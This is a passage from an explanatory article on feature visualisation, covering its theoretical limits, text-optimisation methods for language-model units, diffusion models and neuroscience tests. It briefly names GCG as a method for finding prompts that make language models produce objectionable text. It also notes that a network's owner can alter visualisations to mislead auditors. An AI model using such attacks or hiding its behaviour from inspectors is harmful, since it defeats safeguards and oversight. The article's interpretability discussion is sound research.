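| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
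| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means that for nearly every unit of that kind, another unit has the same visualisation but behaves so differently that no decoder can predict both correctly. Some individual predictions may still be correct.

The brightness pair accounts for several rows of the table. Both units are piecewise linear, both only rise as the image gets brighter, and a tiny ReLU network can compute either of them. Perfect training doesn't rule out either unit, because each has the lowest possible average squared error on some dataset. For a unit $f$, one such dataset gives each training image $x$ the label 1 with probability $f(x)$ and the label 0 otherwise.

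Convexity helps a little, because between any two points on its graph, a convex function never rises above the straight line joining them. On $[0, 1]$, the functions $x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ are both convex and have the same extremes. At $x = 0.5$ they give 0.5 and 0, so a guess of 0.25 is wrong by a quarter of the range instead of half. But at $x = 0.7$ they give 0.7 and 0.4, so the extremes still don't determine whether a value is above or below the midpoint of the range.

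A limit on how fast the activation can change is useful if it is strict. Suppose a unit with a single input rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, and its slope never exceeds 1.2. Its activation must lie between 0.4 and 0.6 at $x = 0.5$, and must be at least 0.88 at $x = 0.9$. With a limit of 2, both brightness units are possible again. Adversarially trained networks tend to respond less steeply to small changes, so the theory gives some reason to expect more reliable images from them.

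That reason is weaker for images with more than one pixel. Geirhos and colleagues measure the distance between two images by the largest change in any pixel. By this measure, $a_L$ and $a_R$ both have a maximum rate of change of 1, the lowest possible for a unit that rises from 0 for a black image to 1 for a white one, but they still have different values for $(1,0)$.

For a weighted sum of one input, the two extremes are two points on a straight line, so they determine everything in between. With two inputs, the extremes can leave the weights unknown, as $a_L$ and $a_R$ show. These two units are also a counterexample to a claim in the proof in *Don't trust your eyes*, that a user can always recover a weighted sum whose lowest point is $(0,0)$. The mistake is small and doesn't change the table, but the guarantee fails in more cases than the proof allows.

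A regulariser can let the user recover the weights of a weighted sum from its best image and highest activation. If the image must have a length of 1, the best image is about $(0.99, 0.11)$ for $a_L$ and $(0.11, 0.99)$ for $a_R$, each with an activation of about 0.91. Multiplying the image by its activation gives the weights. But this works only if the user already knows that the unit computes a weighted sum. A unit that stays at 0 until the sum reaches half its maximum, and then rises twice as fast as the sum, has the same best image and the same highest activation.

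### Do visualisations and photographs activate the same units?

Geirhos and colleagues examined how a trained network, GoogLeNet, processes its visualisations, which the theorems don't show. They argued that if a visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units on the way to the output as photographs of cats do. They chose class outputs because it is clear what these should detect.

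They picked ten classes at random and generated ten images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. For each layer, they compared the activations from two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each activation by its rank within the layer. The correlation is 1 if the units rank in the same order for both images and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For instance, the activations $(5, 0, 2)$ and $(90, 10, 30)$ have a correlation of 1 despite their different sizes. Two other similarity measures led to the same conclusion.

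The raw correlations are hard to interpret, because any two images have something in common. The researchers therefore rescaled them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{other}}}.$$

$s_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average between two photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{other}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.34, 0.50 and 0.30, the score would be $0.04/0.20 = 0.2$. The score is 1 when visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 when they resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do. The researchers left out the few layers where $s_{\text{same}}$ and $s_{\text{other}}$ were almost equal. They compared only a sample of the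 pairs because comparing all of them would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

The score was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, where photographs of cats were about as similar to photographs of pizza as to the visualisation for "cat". The score rose only in the last third. The low scores in the middle layers are more concerning than those in the earliest layers, since a picture can show a cat in unnatural colours or textures. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

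A reviewer suggested that the visualisations might score badly only because they are unlike the training data. To test this, the researchers recomputed the baselines with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new pictures of the same classes as ImageNet, and standard networks are 10% to 15% less accurate on them. NINCO contains only pictures of things outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from either collection still produced much more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph of its class did.

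This shows that unfamiliar content alone doesn't explain the low scores. But the test doesn't closely match the original comparison, because both photographs in each pair came from the unfamiliar collection, while only one image in each original pair was unusual. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer match.

The photographs also make the standard hard to meet. Two photographs of birds resemble each other partly because both contain branches and sky. A visualisation that shows the bird without the branch would therefore score lower, although images were originally generated to leave out such accompaniments. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a misleading image can also pass the check, such as a realistic cow on grass for a unit that detects grass. They therefore describe the check as necessary but not sufficient.

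The low scores are good evidence that people can't use a class visualisation to work out the intermediate steps by which GoogLeNet recognises a photograph. They are weaker evidence about what the class output detects. They also come from one network, one method and ten classes, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

### Newer methods that stay close to photographs

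The work on *Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied a version of the check to a new method. The search starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and maximises

$$a(x) - \lambda \,\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0)\|,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the list of activations in an early layer. The penalty keeps the early activations close to those of the original photograph while the search exaggerates whatever the unit responds to. Across the layers, ordinary visualisations again had low correlations with photographs of their class. The accentuated photographs had higher correlations with them than the photographs had with one another.

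Part of this success is built in, since the search starts from a photograph and penalises images whose activations move away from the photograph's. But the result also depended on the strength of the penalty. Without one, the images drifted towards ordinary visualisations, and when it was very strong, the similarity was excellent in early layers but got worse in later ones. A moderate penalty worked best, perhaps because the search then strengthens what members of a class have in common.

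An accentuated image can score highly and still be a poor explanation. When the search altered a photograph of an iguana to increase the "school bus" output, the picture changed considerably even though the network had detected nothing bus-like in the original, and a viewer could easily have concluded that it had. The method therefore adds an attribution map, which hides changes in regions that didn't contribute to the unit's response. *Feature Accentuation* also warns that keeping the image close to the original may hide irrelevant features that the network has wrongly learned to use.

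In a small prediction test, people chose correctly 58.4% of the time with accentuated photographs, 55.9% with dataset examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The advantage over dataset examples was small but statistically significant. The test used photographs that activate a unit for unusual reasons, the case accentuation was designed for.

VITAL, which matches the activations of reference photographs, should also do well on such a check. In a related comparison, Görgün and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of activations from the last layer before the logits of ResNet-50, using five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five separate clusters, and VITAL's images fell near the middle of the right ones. Images made with the Fourier parameterisation landed at a single point away from the photographs. DeepInversion's images fell into the right clusters, yet it was hard to recognise a dog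 in them. An image can therefore produce activations similar to those of photographs without looking like a photograph to a person. The plot covers only one layer and can distort distances, so it doesn't show how VITAL's images would score in earlier layers.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorems describe the worst unit in a class, but training on photographs might rarely produce such units. Geirhos and colleagues leave this possibility as an open problem, because nobody knows well enough which functions training tends to produce. They argue, however, that their counterexamples are so simple that a network could easily learn them. The brightness units support this, since each needs only one ReLU.

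The theorems also use a prediction's largest error on any input as the measure of its accuracy, and in a real network that error could occur on a noise image that no user cares about. For the brightness pair, the choice of measure matters little, because the two activations differ by 0.5 on average over all levels of brightness. Only measurements can show whether real units with similar visualisations differ as much on photographs.

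The existing measurements are mixed. People predicted GoogLeNet's responses to extreme photographs well above chance. The theorems allow this, since a person's way of reading the images may suit a particular unit, but people can't know in advance whether it does. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested other networks with less extreme photographs, accuracy with generated images fell close to 50%. This fits the theory, in which the extremes don't determine the values in between.

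Geirhos and colleagues also looked for evidence that simpler units are easier to understand, as their theory suggests. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, they started searches from photographs that strongly activate the unit and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from one step to the next. In a perfectly linear unit, it wouldn't change. Units whose gradients changed direction less at the start of the search were easier for people to predict, with a correlation of −0.36. The correlation was weaker over the full 512 steps, and close to zero (0.02) with another measure of linearity. The researchers call this very preliminary evidence, which seems right because the result depends so much on the choice of measure.

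In practice, researchers seldom rely on generated images alone. In the two-pixel example, one measurement at $(1,0)$ distinguishes $a_L$ from $a_R$. For a weighted sum of $n$ inputs plus a constant, $n + 1$ well-chosen measurements determine the unit completely, or 150,529 for GoogLeNet's input size. No finite number is enough for an arbitrary function, but measurements on photographs at least show how the unit behaves on the inputs people care about.

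Adding the next five or ten strongest inputs still doesn't determine how a unit responds to other inputs, because simple functions can share all these peaks and still differ close to them. When Gorton studied the curve features of GoogLeNet in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, she divided the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs from each. She also used drawn curves of known orientation. Such samples provide information about moderate activations that a generated image lacks. The earlier months of tests on the curve detectors also provided this information.

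### Exploration and confirmation

The conference summary of *Don't trust your eyes* recommends feature visualisation for exploration and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. In exploratory use, an image suggests that a unit detects, say, upward curves, and the researcher then looks for evidence that could prove this wrong. In confirmatory use, the researcher already believes that the unit detects curves and treats a curved image as proof. The theorems and the layer check both count against confirmatory use. Geirhos and colleagues also advise researchers to combine the images with dataset examples and other methods, and to run the layer check on any new visualisation method.

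The distinction matters most when an inspector has reason to distrust a network's owner. The owner can change what the network's visualisations show while leaving its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, so Geirhos and colleagues advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on the visualisations.

A generated image can disprove a claim that only certain inputs strongly activate a unit, because anyone can run the image through the network and measure the activation. For example, a generated picture of a car that strongly activates a unit refutes the claim that only images containing dogs can do so. The picture doesn't show how often cars activate the unit in photographs, or what else activates it. It also doesn't prove that no other image would activate the unit more, since gradient ascent may have stopped at a lower local maximum.

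## Language models and image generators

Activation maximisation changes an image in steps too small to see. Text can't be changed this way, because no text lies halfway between the words "green" and "red". Researchers therefore had to change the search method to find text that strongly activates a language model's units. The inputs to image generators can be changed gradually, but the most common kind of generator runs the same network many times at different levels of noise, so a unit may not have one fixed role.

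### Vectors that are not words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes everything else from these lists. BERT, which Google published in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, and its standard version uses embeddings of 768 numbers. Software can follow the gradient with respect to an embedding just as it does with pixels. But only 30,522 points in BERT's embedding space correspond to tokens, and a gradient step almost never lands on one.

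In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) measured how far optimised inputs are from real words. They optimised a one-word input for each of 924 BERT neurons, without any regulariser. The average activation was 42.5 for the optimised vectors and 1.28 for the best real word for each neuron. The average cosine similarity between an optimised vector and the nearest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". Rounding to the nearest word doesn't help, because for 99.7% of the neurons a different word produced the highest activation.

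Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT generally don't encode words, since even the best word reaches only about 3% of the possible activation. The percentage is weak evidence, because the maximum comes from optimised vectors that BERT never receives in normal use. BERT's training placed no limit on its response to them, just as an image classifier's training places none on its response to static. The results for groups of neurons are more informative. When the researchers optimised one input for 250 to 450 neurons that a particular word activates strongly, the resulting vector seemed close in meaning to real words.

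### Blending tokens

An early solution was to let the search use a blend of tokens and gradually force it to choose one. The software gives every token in the vocabulary a score $z_i$ and feeds in the weighted average of the embeddings $e_i$:

$$e = \sum_i p_i e_i, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T).$$

The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 73% and 27% at $T = 1$, but 99.995% and 0.005% at $T = 0.1$. The search starts at a high temperature and lowers it until one token remains at each position. The full method, the Gumbel-softmax trick, also adds random noise to the scores.

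Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, used this trick on a small model that combined language and vision. The short phrases they generated activated the target neurons more strongly than phrases they found by searching a collection of texts.

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, had less success with BERT. They started each search from one of the ten sentences that activated the neuron most, taken from a large collection. In one successful search, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, though the sentence turned into gibberish. Many other searches ended with a lower activation than they started with, even when only one word could change.

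Bäuerle and Wexler traced some failures to the blending. In one run, "hands" was the best word for the position, but it had a very low weight early on, and the search couldn't return to it as the temperature fell. The last three candidates were word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. A blend can activate a unit strongly even when none of its words do so alone. For example, suppose that "red" has the embedding $(1, 0)$, "green" has $(0, 1)$, and a unit computes $4e_1e_2$ from an embedding $(e_1, e_2)$. An equal blend of the two words gives an activation of 1, but each word alone gives 0.

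Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but much less to the words with the most similar embeddings. The gradient is of little use for finding such a word, because at nearby embeddings it doesn't point towards the word.

Inversion, which searches for a sentence that reproduces all the activations of a layer, worked better than searching for one that activates a single neuron. Bäuerle and Wexler used it to recover much of the original sentence, especially from early layers. In some layers "duties" came back as "interests" and "sites" as "venues", so the layer had apparently kept the general meaning but not the exact word. Inversion may have succeeded more often because a whole layer provides far more information about each word than a single neuron does.

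### Letting the gradient propose real tokens

The next approach keeps real tokens in the prompt throughout and uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at one position, replacing token $i$ with token $j$ should change the activation by roughly

$$g \cdot (e_j - e_i).$$

One backward pass gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The estimates can be badly wrong, because swapping a word is a large step. For the unit $4e_1e_2$, the gradient at "red" is $(0, 4)$, so the formula predicts that "green" will raise the activation by 4, but the true change is zero. The software therefore has to run the most promising replacements through the model and measure the activation. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding prompts that make a language model produce objectionable text, already worked this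 way.

GCG's prompts are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a reward for fluent text. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens and a unit with activation $f(t)$, they maximise

$$f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i,$$

where $H_i$ is the cross-entropy of token $i$, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it after the preceding tokens. Unlikely tokens have a high cross-entropy. In short pieces of ordinary text the average was 3.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 40 per token.

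The fluency term serves the same purpose as a natural-image prior does for pictures. Summing the log-probabilities of the tokens gives $\log p(t)$, the log-probability of the whole prompt, so the objective is $f(t) + (\lambda/n)\log p(t)$. Multiplying this objective by $n/\lambda$ gives the same form as regularised image optimisation, $\beta f(t) + \log p(t)$ with $\beta = n/\lambda$. Text has an advantage because a language model computes the probability directly, while image researchers have to approximate the corresponding gradient.

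No single $\lambda$ suits every unit, so the method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), searches with several at once. Thompson and colleagues used eight values from 0.1 to 10 and prompts of 12 tokens:

1. Start with eight random prompts.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient of the objective to select the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt and change one token in each copy to one of these candidates.
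4. Run all 256 copies through the model and measure their activation and fluency.
5. For each $\lambda$, keep the copy with the highest objective, and repeat from step 2.

The search runs for 300 rounds, and every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt to escape local maxima. It produces prompts ranging from fluent ones with modest activations to unreadable ones with high activations. In one test, Thompson and colleagues maximised the lead of "dog" over every other possible next token in Pythia-12B, an openly available language model. They banned "dog" from the prompt because otherwise the search often just repeats the word. A fairly fluent prompt ending in "can quickly startle your" gave "dog" a lead of 0.97 logits. A prompt beginning "canine not running" gave a lead of 3.24, and a string of fragments gave 4.62.

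At activations above 5, one neuron in Pythia's layer 10 responded almost exclusively to phrases that introduce examples, including "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". The search also combined several such phrases, as in "ie example, if", which activated the neuron strongly and would be very hard to find in a dataset. At activations below 5, the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts.

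The outcome depended heavily on the starting prompt. Across 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Words made of two tokens are especially difficult because changing only one of the tokens makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation.

### Beam search and gradients combined

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) aims to make the search less dependent on luck. It builds its starting prompts by beam search, which extends a set of prompts with likely next tokens and keeps the best at each round. It also inserts tokens in the middle of prompts. Without this, the search would produce "foo foo foo" for a unit that responds only to "foo", because the method measures the activation at the last token.

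ADAPT then improves the prompts by changing single tokens. Half of the rounds use the gradient to choose replacements, as GCG does, and the others draw them from the language model's predictions. The prompts are divided into three groups, each with its own reserved places, so one early success can't displace all the alternatives. A penalty on unlikely text grows stronger as the search proceeds.

Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They compared it with GCG, EPO and BEAST, a method that uses beam search without gradients. Their activation ratio is the generated prompt's activation divided by that of the best dataset example. Their activation rank is the prompt's place among the top 15 dataset examples, from 1 (higher activation than all of them) to 16 (higher than none).

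ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of the features, EPO for 78.6% and BEAST for 84.0%. GCG did relatively well in early layers and BEAST in the last ones, while ADAPT was more consistent across layers. The comparison with EPO is somewhat unfair because it measures only activation, while EPO also optimises for fluency. A prompt that reached a higher activation than another method's prompt may still have activated the feature less than the dataset examples did.

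Further experiments showed why the older methods are unreliable. Tokens that the gradient ranked highly were only slightly more likely than others to improve a prompt, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the large improvements. Even from the same starting prompt, repeated GCG runs typically differed by 20% of the highest dataset activation.

Three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than GCG's. GCG prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret (correlation 0.645). But the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its dataset examples, so the ratings measure how well a prompt matches a known pattern, not whether someone could discover the pattern from the prompt.

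Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not make its prompts significantly easier to interpret, and stronger penalties lowered the activation. A prior therefore seems to matter less for text than for images, probably because a single token, unlike a single pixel, already has meaning. A reader can spot "magnet" even in a string of gibberish. The finding may not apply to ordinary neurons, which often respond to more unrelated things than SAE features do.

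### Generated text and dataset examples

People usually interpret a language model's units by looking at dataset examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show that these examples can be misleading. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that most activated a given neuron in the last layer.

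Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear interpretation in each dataset, but none of these interpretations held in the others. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

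To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

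The patterns are real properties of the sentences, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for this. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences that activate a neuron most come from a different region in each dataset. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the top ten may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the neuron. People also find patterns too readily. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

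Generated text avoids the limits of any one dataset. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared generated text with dataset examples on 205 SAE features from Gemma and Llama models. The comparison included only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range meant to match human writing. EPO's text activated 95.1% of the features more strongly than the best dataset examples did. A version of EPO that regularly has another language model rewrite the less important tokens did so for 96.9%.

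Thompson and colleagues had found a smaller advantage. They used EPO to search for text that matched random directions in Pythia and compared the results with the best matches in 100 million tokens of real text. EPO did better overall, but when they limited its prompts to a cross-entropy below 6, the real text did slightly better. Graham and colleagues' limit of 9 allows stranger text, which may explain part of the difference, though the models and targets also differed.

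Some of the generated texts also corrected interpretations of features. For one feature, the dataset examples suggested recent celebrities, but EPO found that famous people from the past activated it more. Another feature had a misleading published description. GPT-4o, given that description and the dataset examples, wrote text that largely failed to activate the feature. EPO's text pointed to the number "1", which the feature mostly responded to. These are selected cases, and the win rates measure activation, not how well people understand the feature.

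Generated text, like generated images, can mislead because the examples that activate a unit most strongly don't show what activates it moderately. A fluency term also favours text with a high probability under its language model, including generic sentences and repeated words. Graham and colleagues found that cross-entropy agreed closely with people's fluency ratings on a subset of texts, but they consider it an imperfect measure.

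The search is slower and less certain for a language model than for an image classifier. One gradient step improves every pixel of an image at once, while EPO has to test hundreds of prompts, each with one token changed.

### Searching inside a diffusion model

Diffusion models can serve as priors for visualising other networks, but their own units also need explaining. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) introduced latent visualisation by optimisation (LVO) for this purpose. They studied a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images in a compressed form called a latent. A network removes noise from the latent over many time steps, and a decoder turns the result into a picture.

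A unit may respond to one thing in the early, noisy steps and to another near the end. Visualising it at all 1,000 time steps would produce far too many images, so LVO selects the steps at which the unit matters most. It runs the training data through the model and records the 20 most active units at each time step. It then picks up to three steps, at least 100 apart, at which the chosen unit is most often among those 20, and runs a separate search for each step.

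The search changes the latent $z$, because going through the decoder to change pixels would be about ten times slower and would add checkerboard patterns to the gradient. At time step $t$ the network expects a certain amount of noise, so LVO can mix in fresh noise $\epsilon$ before every forward pass:

$$z_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon.$$

The model's noise schedule sets $\bar\alpha_t$, which falls as the noise increases. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, for example, the network receives 0.5 times $z$ plus 0.87 times the noise. Adding noise improved the results for some units and worsened them for others, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran the method with and without noise and reported whichever result looked better.

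LVO takes several regularisers from work on classifiers. It shifts, rotates and scales the latent slightly, and it weakens high frequencies in the gradient. Two new penalties keep the latent within the range that the decoder can handle:

$$R_{\text{range}} = \mathrm{mean}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(|z| - 3)^2\big), \qquad R_{\text{moment}} = |\mathrm{mean}(z)| + |\mathrm{sd}(z) - 1|.$$

The range penalty is zero for values between −3 and 3, while a value of 5 contributes 4 to the average. Without this penalty, the pictures tend to be oversaturated. The moment penalty keeps the latent's mean near 0 and its standard deviation near 1, as they are when the model runs normally.

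Even with these regularisers, a search that started from random noise produced only noise for every unit tested. LVO therefore starts from a picture that the diffusion model generates while the software strengthens the chosen unit. This makes it harder to tell where the content of the final image comes from. For one feature, at one time step, the result was a plain image much like the starting picture.

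Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared single channels with SAE features in one layer of the model. One channel produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. One SAE feature produced human figures at two of its three time steps, and another, feature 9984, produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset examples for feature 9984 had no object in common, and their shared diagonal composition was easy to miss without the generated image. The starting pictures showed no consistent diagonal, so the search probably added it.

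Activations were measured, but the images were judged by eye. Feature 9984 reached 10.6, compared with 3 to 4 in normal operation, and the channel with the animal parts reached 14.3, compared with 3 to 5. Both are about three times the normal level or more, so an unusually high activation alone doesn't explain why only one of the images was readable. The SAE is a plausible explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the two kinds of unit also had different regularisers and starting images.

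The choice of regulariser could change what a feature appeared to detect. With weak settings, the image for SAE feature 14 looked like a muddy picture of a crowd. With stronger transformations, it showed cables, which also appear in the feature's dataset examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the stronger settings helped the search escape a poor local maximum. They may be right, but choosing settings partly because the images match the dataset examples makes the match weaker evidence. Unlike a classifier's classes, a diffusion model's hidden units have no known labels to compare the images with.

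## Tests on neurons in the visual brain

Neurons in the visual brain also lack labels for what they detect, but they allow a stricter test of optimised images. Strongly activating the network an image was optimised on only confirms that the search worked. Neuroscientists can show the image to an animal and find out whether it also excites a living neuron.

### Closing the loop

Because a living neuron's response $f(x)$ has no known formula, researchers train a network to stand in for the neuron:

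1. Show an animal many images and record the neuron's response to each.
2. Fit a network $\hat f$ that predicts these responses.
3. Search for the image $x^*$ with the highest predicted response $\hat f(x)$.
4. Show $x^*$ to the same animal together with control images, and compare the responses.

The fourth step is necessary because a model can be right about every photograph and wrong about a generated image. Suppose again that images have two pixels, equally bright in every photograph, and that a neuron's response is $f(x) = x_1$. The model $\hat f(x) = -2x_1 + 3x_2$ predicts the response to every photograph perfectly. Among images of length 1, the one with the highest predicted response is about $(-0.55, 0.83)$, with a prediction of 3.6. The neuron's actual response would be −0.55, lower than its response to a plain grey image. Real models have this weakness too. According to *Foundation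 model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, models trained on natural videos predict responses to such videos well but struggle with artificial stimuli.

### Mouse visual cortex

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues completed the loop in five awake mice. They studied the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes. The neurons carried a protein that glows when they are active, so the researchers could record more than 2,000 of them in each mouse with a microscope. Each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times, each time for half a second.

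The researchers then trained a small convolutional network to predict the responses, taking into account the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. Its accuracy was 77.8% of the maximum that the neurons' variability allows. For each of 150 neurons per mouse, they generated an image by gradient ascent from noise. They blurred the image after every step, gradually reducing the blur, and reduced the high frequencies in the gradient by an amount they chose by eye. They also averaged the gradient over four copies of the model with different starting weights, which weakens patterns that excite only one copy.

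The resulting images contained sharp corners, checkerboards, dotted textures and curved strokes. This was unexpected, because the standard account of V1 predicts Gabor patterns, which are small patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the edges. The checkerboards in particular could have been artefacts of the model, so the recordings from the following days were an important check. The controls included the best Gabor pattern for each neuron, a photograph masked to show only the area that the generated image covers, and the best image for a linear model, which had the same design but no non-linear steps in its shared layers. All had the same average brightness and contrast as the generated images, so higher contrast can't explain the differences.

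| Control image | Neurons tested | Generated image gave the stronger response | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image for a linear model | 750 | 569 (76%) | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 (87%) | 93 | 2 |
| Best masked photograph | 150 | 114 (76%) | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, unmasked | 150 | 102 (68%) | 62 | 11 |

Walker and Sinz counted neurons rather than reporting an average percentage gain. The last three comparisons come from a single mouse. Neurons also generally responded more strongly to the images generated for them than to images generated for other neurons.

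The researchers first selected neurons that responded reliably and that both models predicted reasonably well. Among these, they favoured neurons for which the non-linear model most outperformed the linear one. Such neurons are the most likely to have complicated preferences, so the table can't show how common these preferences are in V1. The researchers also used the model to choose the "best" photograph from 5,000 new ones, and the neuron itself might have responded more strongly to another. Still, the chosen photographs closely resembled the generated images, which suggests that the odd corners and textures are common in natural scenes.

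### Area V4 in macaques

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) reported in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* that generated images could push the activity of sites in V4, a middle stage of the macaque's visual system, beyond naturally occurring levels. A site is the tissue around one electrode, which may pick up signals from more than one neuron.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018) described a first round of these experiments in an earlier conference paper, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*. They recorded from 75 sites in two macaques while the monkeys viewed 640 images of computer-rendered objects on unrelated photographic backgrounds. They then fitted a mapping from the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an already trained network, to the recorded responses. For each site, they ran the search five times from different noise images, changing the pixels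 for 700 steps.

They reported that at 41 of 62 reliable sites (66%), at least one of the five generated images produced a stronger response than any of the 640 controls. The comparison is demanding because the highest of 640 noisy measurements is likely to be an overestimate. But a different set of control photographs might have produced stronger responses. The conference paper doesn't give the average size of the increase.

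A harder task was to excite one site while keeping all the others at baseline, defined as their response to noise. Many of the sites respond to overlapping parts of the image, so a pattern that excites one easily excites its neighbours. The search now rewarded a high predicted response at the target and penalised departures from baseline elsewhere. When targeted, only 19 of the 62 sites (31%) responded more strongly than they had to any of the controls. Activity at the other sites was generally lower than with the first kind of image, but still above baseline. Even this partial control is informative, because an image that was simply more intense would tend to excite many sites together.

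### Evolving images without a model

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used an image generator to evolve images directly from the recordings, without a predictive model. *XDream* describes this kind of gradient-free search. The generator turns a set of codes into images, which are shown to the animal while the software records how strongly the neuron responds to each. The software then keeps the codes that produced the strongest responses, and combines and alters them to make the next set.

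The generator in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* is the same kind that Nguyen and colleagues used to visualise classifiers. The study's researchers argue that the generator isn't limited to realistic objects, because codes unlike those it was trained on can produce many combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures. That makes the prior looser than one that permits only convincing photographs, but it still limits what the search can find.

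Errors in a predictive model can't affect an evolved image, because the search scores every candidate by the neuron's measured response. But this method needs more recording time. Each search targets one site and requires many presentations, whereas Walker and Sinz could reuse one set of recordings to generate images for 150 neurons in a mouse. Researchers can also use a fitted model later, for example to predict how the neuron would respond if part of the image changed.

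### Human brain scans

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so the human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Each voxel, the smallest unit in an fMRI scan, is a small block of tissue containing a very large number of neurons. Researchers can therefore infer little about any one neuron from an image that excites the voxel or region containing it.

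Shinkle and Lescroart, in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, showed their images to people. They ran film clips through Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and recorded about 78,000 activations per frame from layers throughout the network. A linear regression predicted each voxel's response from these activations. They generated images by treating the regression as one more layer and backpropagating its gradient to the image, using random transformations and the Fourier parameterisation from *Feature Visualization*.

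The images for single voxels matched what neuroscientists already knew. Images for an early visual area had high-contrast patches in the expected part of the picture, and images for face-selective regions had eyes and mouths. A group of voxels outside the established regions produced images resembling upright bodies, a finding that Shinkle and Lescroart say still needs to be tested by experiment.

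Two people in the scanner viewed images optimised for five whole brain regions. For each region, the images optimised for the other four served as controls. In each person, four of the five regions responded most to their own images. The difference was significant for three regions in one person (those selective for faces, bodies and scenes) and only for the face region in the other. In a further test, four people viewed images optimised for the average prediction from four others. The face region, the body region and the early visual area V3 responded significantly more to their own images. So the images are selective, and the selectivity carries over to new people. But the controls included no photographs, so the experiment can't show that the images excite a region more than a good photograph would.

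### Do faces appear without a learned prior?

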